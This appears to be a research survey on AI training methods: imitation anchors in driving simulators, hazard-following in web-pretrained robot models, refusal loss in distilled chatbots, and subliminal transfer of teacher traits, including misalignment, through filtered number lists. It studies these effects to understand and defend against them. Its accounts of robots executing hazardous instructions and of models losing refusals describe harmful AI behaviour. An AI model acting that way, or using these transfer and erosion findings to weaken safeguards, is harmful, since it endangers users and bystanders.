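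### An anchor at the start or throughout

Engineers could also use the human data only at the start, by cloning a policy from it and then improving that policy with ordinary self-play. In the narrow-road game, this would be enough to preserve the human convention. A clone that swerves right 90% of the time scores better against its copies as it swerves right more often, so self-play would move it towards 100%. When two conventions are equally good, the starting policy can determine which one self-play reaches.

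Speed is different because the reward always favours going faster. A policy that began at human speed would gain a little from each small increase, so it would probably drift above human speed over time. Only a penalty that stays in force can prevent this. The robot that copied demonstrations and then switched to RL lost its copied policy almost immediately, but that was because its critic was untrained.

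There is little direct evidence for driving. Both Lu and colleagues and Cornelisse and colleagues kept their imitation term throughout training, so their results do not show what would have happened if it had been removed later on. Cornelisse and colleagues also measured how far a policy trained by self-play alone was from the anchor's behaviour, and found that the distance grew throughout training. That policy started from random driving rather than from a clone, but the result suggests that nothing in the reward draws a policy back towards human habits.

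*TerraZero* (2026) argues that a permanent anchor ties behaviour to the recorded data and keeps self-play from exploring more freely. A better anchor might do less harm, and *SPACeR* (2025) uses a large imitation model as its anchor. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, running that model takes so much compute that *SPACeR*'s policies trained for only 1 billion steps, compared with 20 billion for their own.

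### Other closed-loop tests

*Argus* (2026) adds recordings of human driving at the end of training. Its policy first trained for 60 billion steps, entirely in self-play. On AlpaSim, a simulator whose scenes come from real drives, it trailed the best camera-based planners by 17.3 points on one set of scenes and 7.1 on another. It then trained for another 342 million steps, under 1% of the original number, on a mixture of self-play and recorded scenes, and overtook every camera-based planner on both sets. One likely reason is that the recordings included motorway driving, at speeds that the self-play towns and cities did not allow. The extra training lowered the policy's score on a different simulator, HUGSIM, by 4.5 points to 71.2, still far above the best planner's 51.3.

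In this case the recordings mainly gave the policy more realistic scenes to practise in. *DriveZero* (2026) suggests that such practice may not need self-play. It compared self-play, in which up to ten copies of the policy shared the road, against training a single car among recorded and rule-based traffic. Self-play had no consistent advantage across six closed-loop tests.

All these results come from simulators, and Cornelisse and colleagues say it is an open question how well theirs would carry over to real roads. Sisask and colleagues intend to put a policy in a real car in Tartu, but they consider its collision and off-road rates currently too high. Their simulator also gives the policy the exact position and speed of nearby vehicles, even those a wall would hide from a real car's sensors.

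## Web-trained models as the starting point for robots

The driving simulators gave each policy the positions of nearby vehicles as numbers. A household robot must work from camera images and instructions in ordinary language, and it will encounter many objects that no demonstration included. Engineers therefore often start with a model that has learned about objects and language from the web, then train it further on robot demonstrations. The result is a vision-language-action model, or VLA.

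*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. An image encoder turns camera pictures into numbers, a language model combines these with the instruction, and an action decoder produces the movements. The encoder and language model are first trained on web data. The robot training is usually done by behavioural cloning, with the instruction as part of the input.

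Open X-Embodiment, one of the main collections of robot data, has about a million demonstrations from 22 types of robot. The web has far more data, including many warnings against things like putting forks in sockets or phones on stoves. If those warnings influenced a robot's movements, web training would make robots safer as well as quicker to teach.

### What the robot gains

In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked a real robot arm to pick up the item above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character. Their VLA succeeded in 60% of 30 attempts. Nothing in the robot data identified the character, so the model must have learned to recognize him from web training.

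VLAs can also learn a task from fairly few demonstrations. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Safety*, trained a VLA called π0.5 to move around objects held in a simulated human hand. With 500 demonstrations per task, it succeeded in 51.3% of attempts and collided in 10.0%. With 50, it succeeded in 48.9% and collided in 12.7%. The test design implies about 150 attempts for each version, so they had roughly 15 and 19 collisions, a difference that could be due to chance. The study did not include a version without web training, so it is unclear how much of this efficiency came from the web.

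### Why a warning might not reach the arm

Many action decoders output only movements, so a robot that uses one can't refuse in words as a chatbot can. The closest it can come to refusing is to stay still or back away, and recordings of successful tasks contain few examples of either. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that imitation learning reproduces only the behaviour in its demonstrations and does not explicitly enforce safety when the robot is in use.

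The demonstrations also contain few hazards. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *RoboShackles* that nobody can safely or ethically record robots injuring people. Nothing in the training directly discourages unsafe actions, as with the skill prior PARROT, which learned only from safe steps. A robot that has learned to put a plug into a socket may therefore also put a fork into one, since the two tasks look similar and need nearly the same movement.

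A third possibility is that robot training damages the knowledge itself.

### What happens to the original knowledge

Hancock and colleagues tested this with 12 sets of questions about images. OpenVLA, a widely used VLA, scored zero on ten of them, including one about text in pictures on which the model it was built from scored 42.5%. Some of the sets are multiple-choice, so even guessing would earn some points. OpenVLA had therefore probably lost the ability to answer in words, though some of its knowledge may have survived.

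Their own VLA kept over 85% of the original model's performance. It writes its movements as ordinary text, such as an instruction to move forward by 4.2 centimetres, so the robot data look more like the original model's training data. The training also uses low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights fixed and adjusts only a small set of added ones.

To separate the two changes, Hancock and colleagues trained another version with the same method but replaced the digits in its movements with rarely used tokens. It did about as well on the image questions, but it succeeded on the Ash Ketchum task only 30% of the time, compared with 60% for the version that used digits. So a robot can keep much of its web knowledge and still fail to act on it. Writing out movements is also slow. Each cycle took a median of 6.1 seconds, which is far too long to react to a moving hand.

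Other ways of preserving knowledge have also helped. Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Generalization in Vision–Language–Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations*, froze one of OpenVLA's two image encoders, wrote actions as digits, and mixed web data into the robot training. These changes raised the success rate from 52.4% to 76.6% in scenes with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting and objects. They also made the robot less sensitive to wording. When an instruction to pick up a can was rephrased, ordinary OpenVLA's success rate fell from 36.7% to 12.1%, while the modified version's fell only from 90.3% to 84.5%.

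Mixing in web data isn't always enough to preserve a model's knowledge. π0.5 was also trained on such a mixture, but Hancock and colleagues found that it scored only 10% on the questions about text in pictures. Neither study tested whether preserving knowledge made a robot safer.

### Safe and hazardous versions of the same task

A robot that fails to put a power bank on a hot stove may have recognised the danger, or it may simply lack the skill. To tell these apart, *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of simulated tasks that need similar movements but differ in their danger, such as putting a power bank on a tray and putting it on a stove.

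The full collection has 51 hazardous scenarios, and the main test used ten pairs. Chen and colleagues trained four VLAs on 1,000 demonstrations of the safe tasks, with no hazardous instructions. They recorded how often each model finished a task, and how often the arm or object reached a critical position where the outcome was imminent. The table gives averages over the ten pairs.

| Model | Safe task finished | Hazardous task finished | Critical position reached in hazardous task |
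|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7% | 6% | 13% |
| VLA-Adapter | 25% | 22% | 44% |
| NORA | 28% | 23% | 50% |
| π0 | 36% | 33% | 61% |

For all four models, the success rate on hazardous tasks was more than 80% of the success rate on safe ones. Hazardous behaviour also increased during training. Early on, π0 never dropped a harmful item into a drinking glass, but by the end it did so in 34% of attempts.

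The clearest exception was putting an egg in a microwave. NORA reached the critical position in 48% of attempts at the safe version but only 8% with the egg, and π0's rate fell from 35% to 11%. The drop could come from web knowledge about exploding eggs or equally from trouble with an unfamiliar object. The experiment cannot distinguish the two.

The results also held on a real robot arm. Across five groups of tasks, with 100 attempts at each instruction, π0 completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the hazardous ones. It handed a dangerous object to a soft mannequin representing a baby in 82% of attempts at that task.

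This is good evidence that web training doesn't by itself stop a robot from following dangerous instructions. It is weaker evidence that robot training removed a tendency to refuse them, because Chen and colleagues did not test whether the original models refused the same requests.

### Adding refusals to the demonstrations

Chen and colleagues then generated recordings in which the robot starts a hazardous task, approaches the area and returns to a safe position, and mixed these equally with the safe demonstrations. On the real arm, π0 now finished only 0.4% of the hazardous tasks and 47.4% of the safe ones, the latter about the same as before. In simulation, most of the remaining failures were in pairs whose safe and hazardous versions looked very similar, such as handing things to a baby. The recorded refusals came from the same kinds of scenario as the tests, so it is still unclear whether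 the robot would refuse a new kind of hazard.

*RoboShackles* counts a robot model as refusing if it stays still. Yin and colleagues used an image generator to add hazards to real pictures of robots, then checked whether 13 models responded with any movement. Nearly all of them almost always did. This probably overstates the danger, since moving a knife away from a hand would also count as unsafe. Training one model to stay still in such scenes reduced how often it moved from 98.9% to 9.7% of the time. Its success rate on one set of ordinary tasks also fell, from 73.7% to 64.1%. The model may have learned partly to recognise edited pictures, because all the hazardous training pictures were edited and none of the safe ones were.

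### Success and safety come apart

*LIBERO-Safety* mainly tests physical safety, such as avoiding obstacles and not gripping too hard. Cui and colleagues trained eight VLAs on 19,664 collision-free simulated demonstrations. In their tests, any violation ends the attempt and counts as a failure.

Collisions caused few of the failures in the obstacle tests that reported them separately. On tabletop tasks with familiar obstacles, π0.5 succeeded in 58.0% of attempts and collided in 2.7%, so about 39% failed without a collision. Typical causes were stopping too cautiously, moving back and forth until time ran out, and picking up the wrong object. A conventional motion planner with exact knowledge of the scene did much better on the hand-held obstacles, with 87% success and no collisions.

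A stable success rate could also hide an increase in collisions. When Cui and colleagues changed the robot's starting position, success rose from 58.0% to 60.3%, while collisions rose from 2.7% to 4.7%. When they rearranged the objects, success fell by less than two percentage points, but collisions more than doubled, to 6.3%.

The gap is larger under stricter safety rules. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked robots for using excessive force, tilting a carried object far enough to risk a spill, and moving nearby objects by more than five millimetres. Fifteen models succeeded in over 90% of tabletop tasks, but 18–28% of their attempts broke a rule. In kitchen tasks, 38–56% of the successful attempts broke a rule. More capable models weren't always safer. GR00T-N1.7 succeeded 24.8 percentage points more often than the original OpenVLA, but 72.0% of its attempts were free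 of violations, compared with 77.4% for OpenVLA.

### When web knowledge does recognise a hazard

Chen and colleagues also had a separate web-trained model, Qwen3-VL-32B, judge whether each task was dangerous. Given the instruction and a camera image, it recognised every electrical, fire and privacy hazard, 93% of the hazards to people, and about three-quarters of the food and chemical hazards. It missed every hazard to property, such as throwing away valuables, and wrongly flagged a third of the safe tasks in the fire category. It seems to have recognised hazards mostly through language, since it caught 92% of them from the instruction alone but only 24% from the image alone.

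Chen and colleagues suggest that robot training may suppress such knowledge, bypass it, or fail to use it. But the judge was a different model from the one π0 was built on, and it was asked directly about harm. π0 may have started with much less of this knowledge.

Cui and colleagues gave a similar test to two models for robot reasoning. One refused 80% of openly malicious instructions, 40% of those with a physical hazard and 20% of those with a subtle trap. The other refused 56%, 72% and 36%, respectively. The benchmark's training data contained none of these instructions, so their refusals came from earlier training. However, the models only judged a still image and an instruction, and the test did not measure how often they refused safe requests.

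*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) uses web knowledge to influence how a robot moves. A web-trained model rates each camera image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room the robot has to manoeuvre. A critic learns from these ratings to predict whether the robot can still stay safe. When the critic predicts that it can't, training ignores the task reward and optimizes only for safety. Across five environments, the total safety cost was on average 57% lower than with SafeVLA, an earlier safety method, and success was 13 percentage points higher. Part of the gain may come from the new training rule rather than from web knowledge. Tayal and Nambi also designed the system for safety, so their results show that web knowledge can make a robot safer when engineers build it into the training, but not that this happens as a side effect.

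### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have trained the same robot with and without web pretraining and compared how safely it behaved.

The closest evidence comes from *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which compares several robot models in 66 simulated scenarios with hazards. OpenVLA-OFT, which starts from a web-trained model, had the best overall results, and ACT, a simpler imitation policy, had the worst. The weaker models also failed in more dangerous ways, rather than by being too careful. This fits the idea that web training improves physical safety, but the models also differ in size, design and robot data, any of which could explain the result.

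On the tabletop tasks with familiar obstacles, π0.5 succeeded 58.0% of the time and its predecessor π0 only 0.7%. Cui and colleagues attribute π0.5's overall lead to its joint training on internet data and on planning sub-tasks. The comparison cannot separate these two causes, and π0.5's poor scores on image questions make broad web knowledge a less convincing explanation.

Web training could make a robot safer or less safe. Better recognition of objects should help a robot avoid hitting them. But the ability that lets a robot find Ash Ketchum without a demonstration could also let it find a fork and put it in a socket. A robot without web training might fail to do this only because it can't recognize a fork, and so look safer. A fair experiment would give both robots the same design, train them until they were equally good at the safe tasks, and then compare them on the hazardous versions.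 The robot without web training would probably need many more demonstrations to reach that level.

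## Distillation on ordinary data and the loss of refusals

Unlike most robot models, chatbots can refuse in words, and their developers usually train them to refuse harmful requests. A company that wants a small, cheap chatbot may start with a small model that has had this training and improve it by distillation from a larger one. The training data are typically harmless instructions, such as a request for a summary, but the small model often becomes more willing to help with harmful requests.

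A common loss gives equal weight to ordinary training and to matching the teacher:

L = ½ · [−log q(y | x)] + ½ · KL(p ‖ q)

Here x is the instruction, y is the reference answer in the data set, and p and q are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to possible answers.

Suppose the instruction is to name an instrument that is easy to learn, and the reference answer is "drum". The teacher gives drum a probability of 0.6, tambourine 0.3 and violin 0.1. One student gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The ordinary half of the loss is 0.69 for both students, because it depends only on the probability they give the reference answer. The divergence from the teacher is 0.02 for the first student and 0.30 for the second, so averaging the two halves gives losses of 0.36 and 0.50. The teacher's probabilities therefore add information about the other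 answers, which the data set doesn't provide, and this lets a student learn more from each example.

Neither half of the loss measures how the student responds to harmful requests. The usual KL penalty in RL keeps a model close to an earlier version of itself, but the KL term here pulls the student towards the teacher, and only on harmless instructions.

### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Researchers first saw this problem in ordinary fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) summarises experiments in which GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 gave more harmful answers after training on Alpaca and Dolly, two sets of general instructions. In other experiments, training examples formatted as lists, bullet points or maths tended to weaken safety the most.

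Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, trained a Llama 2 chat model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Its maths score rose from 20.3% to 33.4%, but the attack success rate on one set of harmful requests rose from 2.8% to 11.0%.

One explanation for the loss of refusals is that a network forgets old skills when it trains only on new ones. Another is that refusals depend heavily on how a response begins. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, cite earlier evidence that the effects of safety training can be concentrated in the first few tokens. If so, training on thousands of examples in which the model starts helping straight away could be enough to weaken its refusals.

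### Three model families and two formats

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) tested whether distillation has the same effect. The students were Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with two or three billion parameters that had already learned to refuse harmful requests. The teachers were models from the same families with seven to nine billion parameters. The researchers trained the students on about 11,400 harmless instructions from Dolly, using the combined loss above.

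They also varied the format of the training text. The chat format contains special markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, while the non-chat format presents the same instruction as plain text. All the main tests used the chat format because deployed chatbots normally do.

The table gives attack success rates on four tests. Usefulness is a score out of 100 for how much the model's answers to ordinary instructions overlap with reference answers.

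| Student | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before | 3.0% | 7.3% | 26.7% | 12.2% | 19.8 |
| Llama, non-chat | 3.1% | 6.0% | 27.4% | 29.8% | 24.8 |
| Llama, chat | 5.0% | 8.8% | 30.9% | 39.8% | 29.0 |
| Gemma, before | 0.0% | 1.5% | 16.0% | 11.6% | 22.4 |
| Gemma, non-chat | 0.0% | 1.5% | 19.2% | 14.3% | 23.6 |
| Gemma, chat | 4.0% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 19.6% | 30.2 |
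| Qwen, before | 0.0% | 2.8% | 36.3% | 17.7% | 22.5 |
| Qwen, non-chat | 1.1% | 3.3% | 34.9% | 17.8% | 24.0 |
| Qwen, chat | 5.9% | 11.0% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 29.0 |

With the chat format, every student became less safe on every test. The largest increases were Gemma's on SORRY-Bench, from 16.0% to 51.4%, and Llama's on HarmBench, from 12.2% to 39.8%. Without the chat format, Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench rose by 3.1 points, and the only large increase was Llama's on HarmBench.

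The safer students also learned less. Gemma's usefulness rose by 7.8 points with the chat format but only 1.3 without it, so the comparison controls for the number of examples but not for the skill gained. Mixing the formats gives a better idea of the trade-off. With half the examples in each format, Gemma kept 93% of the full gain in usefulness and 65% of the full increase on SORRY-Bench.

Non-chat training also looks less safe when the tests use the non-chat format. On SORRY-Bench in that format, the attack success rate was 19.9% for the original Gemma and 41.0% for the student trained without chat markers. For Qwen, the rates were 44.9% and 57.7%. Non-chat training evidently erodes refusals, but mostly in a format the main tests leave out. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can enforce the chat format, but people who download the model can use any format.

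Budathoki and colleagues also measured how distillation changed the models' "refusal direction", which is the average difference between a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts. On a scale where 1 means no change, Gemma's direction had a similarity to the original of 0.53 after chat-format distillation and 0.99 after non-chat distillation. Both measurements used the chat format, so they don't rule out larger changes in the non-chat format.

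### When teacher and student use different formats

Budathoki and colleagues argue that the student's format is the main cause of the loss. To test this, they gave the teacher and student different formats. The attack success rates were:

| Student's format | Teacher's format | Llama, SORRY-Bench | Llama, HarmBench | Gemma, SORRY-Bench | Gemma, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-chat | Non-chat | 27.4% | 29.8% | 19.2% | 14.3% |
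| Non-chat | Chat | 26.4% | 11.4% | 16.9% | 12.5% |
| Chat | Non-chat | 28.3% | 13.4% | 18.3% | 12.8% |
| Chat | Chat | 30.9% | 39.8% | 51.4% | 19.6% |

All the large increases came when the teacher's and student's formats matched, including Llama's on HarmBench with both in non-chat format. When only the student used the chat format, its rates were just 1.2 to 2.3 points above the original model's. That is slightly worse than when only the teacher used it, but on SORRY-Bench the difference is at most nine of 440 requests. If the student's format were the main cause, a student with the chat format should lose many of its refusals whatever the teacher's format. Elsewhere in the paper, Budathoki and colleagues call matched chat formats the primary source of the loss, which fits these results better.

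The result for the student with the chat format and a non-chat teacher is still puzzling. Half of this student's loss is ordinary training in the chat format, and ordinary training alone brought Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench to 53.2%. With a non-chat teacher supplying the other half, the rate was only 18.3%. Perhaps the teacher's probabilities fitted the student's format so badly that the student learned very little. Usefulness scores would help settle this, but the paper gives only safety results for the mismatched formats.

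### What distillation adds to ordinary fine-tuning

Gemma's 53.2% also suggests that much of the damage is not specific to distillation. With the chat format, ordinary fine-tuning on the same data was slightly worse than distillation for Gemma on SORRY-Bench and for Qwen on both SORRY-Bench and HarmBench. Distillation was clearly worse only on HarmBench, for Llama (39.8%, against 22.5% for fine-tuning) and Gemma (19.6% against 13.3%). The fine-tuning results for AdvBench and JailbreakBench appear to mix fractions with percentages, so they cannot be used for this comparison.

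The two HarmBench gaps depend on the exact loss. Some engineers use KL(q ‖ p), which mainly penalises a student for favouring answers that have low probability under the teacher. With this loss, Llama's chat-format rate on HarmBench was 26.6% and Gemma's was 16.9%, much closer to the fine-tuning results. Llama's non-chat rate dropped from 29.8% to 12.6%, almost the same as its rate before distillation.

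This also weakens the paper's case against the explanation that non-chat students might seem safer only because they are worse at following instructions. Budathoki and colleagues reject that explanation because the non-chat Llama student was both less useful and less safe on HarmBench than a Llama model fine-tuned in the chat format. But that comparison relies on the 29.8% figure, and with the other version of the loss, the non-chat student is safer than the fine-tuned model.

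The teachers may also have contributed to the loss. The paper describes them in one place as fine-tuned, and they have higher usefulness scores than the original large models (30.4 compared with 20.2 for Llama, and 31.5 compared with 22.9 for Gemma). Ordinary fine-tuning in the chat format raised the large Gemma's own rate on SORRY-Bench from 12.1% to 46.4%. If the Gemma teacher had already lost refusals this way, it could have passed on some of the loss, since students can pick up traits that don't appear in their training data.

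### Training on refusals can backfire

An obvious remedy is to distil refusals directly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, aiming to make small models safer in languages other than English. They gave about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three students to copy its written answers. OpenAI doesn't reveal o1-mini's probabilities, so the researchers could use only the ordinary half of the loss, with o1-mini's answers as the reference.

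The table gives attack success rates on 3,150 new prompts. The teacher's rate was 3.1%.

| Student | Before | Trained on all answers | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Llama's increase with all answers was not statistically significant. The increases for Gemma and Qwen were significant and recurred when the team repeated the training. Updating all of Gemma's weights, instead of a small added set, gave a similar rate of 19.8%.

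Zhang and colleagues suspected that the teacher's more nuanced answers were causing the harm. An automated judge classed 57% of the teacher's answers as simple refusals and a third as "boundary" responses, which stay safe but engage with a sensitive subject, such as a controversial piece of history. Training only on the simple refusals made Llama and Qwen safer than they had been at the start, and harmed Gemma less than training on all the answers did. The smaller data set may explain part of the difference between the two kinds of training, because less training usually does less damage, but it can't explain why Llama and Qwen improved.

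The students' scores on school maths fell by about four to nine points with either set of answers, so the purer data did not stop them from losing other skills. Training on flat refusals could also make a model decline harmless questions that sound dangerous, which a maths test wouldn't detect.

Another possible cause is that the students exaggerated the teacher's rare unsafe answers. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that distillation passes on a teacher's errors disproportionately. Qwen's improved language skills also contributed. Many of its original answers in Swahili were incoherent, and the test doesn't count incoherent answers as unsafe. After training, its answers in Swahili and Javanese were more often coherent, and more of them were harmful.

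### Cases with little or no loss

Some students keep nearly all their refusals. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, trained students on a normal teacher's answers to at most 1,000 harmless prompts. The attack success rate was 1% for the Llama teacher and 2% for its student, and 4% and 6% for the Qwen pair. With only 100 test prompts, these are differences of one or two answers. The students may have changed so little because they were trained less. They went through their examples three times, while students in the chat-format study went through over ten times as many examples eight times.

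Results for released models are mixed. DeepSeek trained Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 outputs from its large reasoning model, R1. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that these students have no documented safety training. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the largest student with Llama 3.3, the model it came from. The student was less safe on all four tests. On a code-execution test, 43.2% of its responses were safe, compared with 70.4% for Llama 3.3.

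Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested the six students in Chinese in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, and found that four were worse than the original models at identifying risky content and two were better. The 8-billion-parameter Llama's score rose from 69.2% to 76.5%, which they attribute to the Chinese text in the training data. But they compared that student with the version of Llama tuned to follow instructions, while *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* lists the version without that tuning as the student's starting point. Latif and colleagues warn that released models can differ in so many ways that comparisons between them are hard to interpret.

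### Protecting and restoring refusals

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. A safety prompt is a standing instruction to be helpful while avoiding harm. When Lyu and colleagues used one during both maths training and testing, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 18.1%. When they added it only for testing, the rate was 1.1%. The maths score was 30.0% instead of 33.5%, so the model kept most of its improvement in maths.

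They also added examples of refusals to the maths data. This brought the attack success rate close to zero on requests similar to the examples, but the rate stayed high on harmful requests mixed with maths problems. Changing the prompt reduced the rate on these as well.

In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to train a student model whose refusals would survive later training. The teacher was SafeLM, a small model whose developers had built safety into its pretraining, partly by rewriting risky web text. The researchers used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the responses, and then trained the student on harmless maths problems. The average success rate of attacks on the student rose from 0.2% to 5.2%. For a student with conventional safety training, it rose from 2.6% to 14.2%.

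A student trained on responses written by SafeLM began at 0.3% but rose to 15.5% after the maths training, so copying the teacher's examples was not enough, as in the helicopter experiments. The choice of teacher also mattered, since on-policy distillation from a conventionally trained teacher gave 15.8%. SafeLM's benefit was smaller for a larger Llama student (11.9% against 16.7%). For the small student, the benefit disappeared when a fifth or more of the later training data was harmful.

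A separate safe teacher isn't always necessary. In Erichson and Dong (2026), *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, the teacher is a frozen copy of the student with extra safety context in its prompt. This balanced safety and reasoning better than distillation from an outside teacher did. Even an overly cautious teacher can work. *SafeSteer* (2026) used one that refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but its students did not learn to do the same.

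Latif and colleagues used only 30 training prompts to restore refusals in VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model. At each step, their method makes 30 slightly altered copies of the model and scores them on refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. It then shifts the model's weights towards those of the better copies, while also pulling them back towards their starting values to protect the model's reasoning. Unsafe answers became less common, and the model kept most of its maths accuracy. However, the same AI judge scored answers in both training and the final test, so part of the improvement may come from learning to score well with that judge.

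## What a distilled student inherits that its training data does not show

The chat models in the previous experiments refused less after training on harmless text. A developer may also worry that a student will pick up an unwanted habit from its teacher. In some experiments, students did so even after researchers removed every training example that showed the habit. In others, students learned nearly everything a teacher does without acquiring a skill that the teacher has but no longer shows.

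### A preference passed on through numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues published the best-known example in *Nature* in April 2026. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment that September. It has four steps:

1. Give a language model a standing instruction that it loves a certain animal, such as owls. This model is the teacher.
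2. Have the teacher continue lists of random numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on 10,000 of these answers, without the instruction. This copy is the student.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

A student trained on lists of numbers from a teacher instructed to favour an animal tends to name that animal more often than a control student does. The control also trains on lists of numbers, but from a model without the instruction. Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning. They also reported it when the training data was code or reasoning text, and when the teacher was misaligned. According to Nature Asia, they acknowledged that the mechanism was unclear and that traits like a favourite animal are simple.

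The replication confirmed the effect in Qwen, one of the original models. In a new test with politicians, a Qwen student whose teacher was instructed to love Donald Trump mentioned him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, which the original study did not include. Even in Qwen, some students became less likely to name their teacher's favorite animal, including when that animal was an elephant, dog or tiger.

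Inspecting the data would not have helped much, because a simple classifier scored only 0.53 at distinguishing a teacher's numbers from control numbers, and guessing scores 0.5.

A behavioural test could miss the trait too. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen student named wolves in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same standing instruction as its training, but in only 12.9% with no instruction. The original model named them in 8.9%. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the student's weights instead of a small added set, and they concluded that it was a fragile by-product of training only the added weights. But Tang, Anand and Paulo have since produced the effect in a small model while training all its weights (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026).

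### What one small training step guarantees

Cloud and colleagues saw the effect mainly when teacher and student started from the same network. They also proved a theorem about this case, and Zhang and Chen (2026) restate the theorem in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*.

Suppose two networks start with identical weights, and training then moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. The outputs that the student will copy change by about JΔ, where J records how strongly each output responds to each weight. The student now takes one small training step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. This moves its weights by

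η · JᵀJΔ

where η is the step size. To compare the two movements, multiply them weight by weight and add up the products. A positive total means that the student moved partly in the teacher's direction. The total is

Δ · (η · JᵀJΔ) = η · |JΔ|²

which cannot be negative, because it is a positive number times a square. It is zero only if the teacher's training left the copied outputs unchanged. If the teacher's movement was a single training step towards some trait, then the student's step cannot lead away from that trait, to a first approximation. This is true whatever inputs the student trains on.

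A made-up network with two weights, a and b, shows how this works. Both weights start at 0, the copied output is a + b, and the strength of the trait is a. Training raises the teacher's a to 1, so its output becomes 1. The student learns only from this output, and because both of its weights affect the output equally, training raises each to 0.5. The student now has half the teacher's trait, although its training data contained no measurement of a. If the copied output had been b alone, the student would have learned nothing. In a student wired so that the trait's strength was −a, copying a + b would have weakened the trait.

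The theorem covers only one small training step, but real students take thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests a longer run. The network had ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three spare outputs. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same random weights the teacher had started from, and learned to copy only the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. Although the student never saw a digit in training, it recognised 55% of them on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

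The student's training steps pointed towards better digit recognition 78% of the time, but only slightly, with an average agreement of 0.0075 on a scale where 1 means exactly the same direction. When Kitkana and Arora removed this small component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, though the student copied the spare outputs just as well as before. A KL penalty that held the student near its starting behaviour early in training left accuracy at 49%.

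A student that starts from the same network as its teacher does not always inherit the teacher's traits. Zhang and Chen trained networks to recognise both digits and clothes, then trained the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. The student started from the same network as the teacher and learned to copy only its digit outputs. A small fully connected student picked up 41% of the teacher's confusion, and wider ones less. Convolutional networks, a common design for images, picked up almost none, apparently because they used largely separate weights for the two tasks. Transfer also weakened when training had moved the teacher very far from the shared starting point, where the approximation behind the theorem no longer holds.

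### How small differences could add up

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, propose a mechanism for language models. For each list of numbers r, they calculate a preference gap:

G = log P(r | owl instruction) − average of log P(r | neutral instructions)

If a list has a probability of 0.0012 with the owl instruction and 0.0010 without it, the gap in log probability is ln 1.2, or about 0.18. Some lists have negative gaps, but the average over everything the owl teacher writes cannot be negative, because it equals a KL divergence between the teacher's behaviour with and without the instruction. A student that starts as the same model has the same gaps, so on average, training on the teacher's lists shifts it slightly towards how it would behave with the owl instruction.

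Single examples gave only weak support for this, with a correlation of 0.05 to 0.27 between an example's gap and the change it caused in the student. Liu and colleagues then sorted the examples into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each group for 200 steps. A group's average gap and its student's total movement towards the trait had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.85. In Qwen, larger gaps also led to clearly more owl answers and more malicious ones, but this pattern was much weaker in Llama.

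*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process inside the network. The instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in a certain direction, and training shifts the student's in nearly the same direction. Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of the trait.

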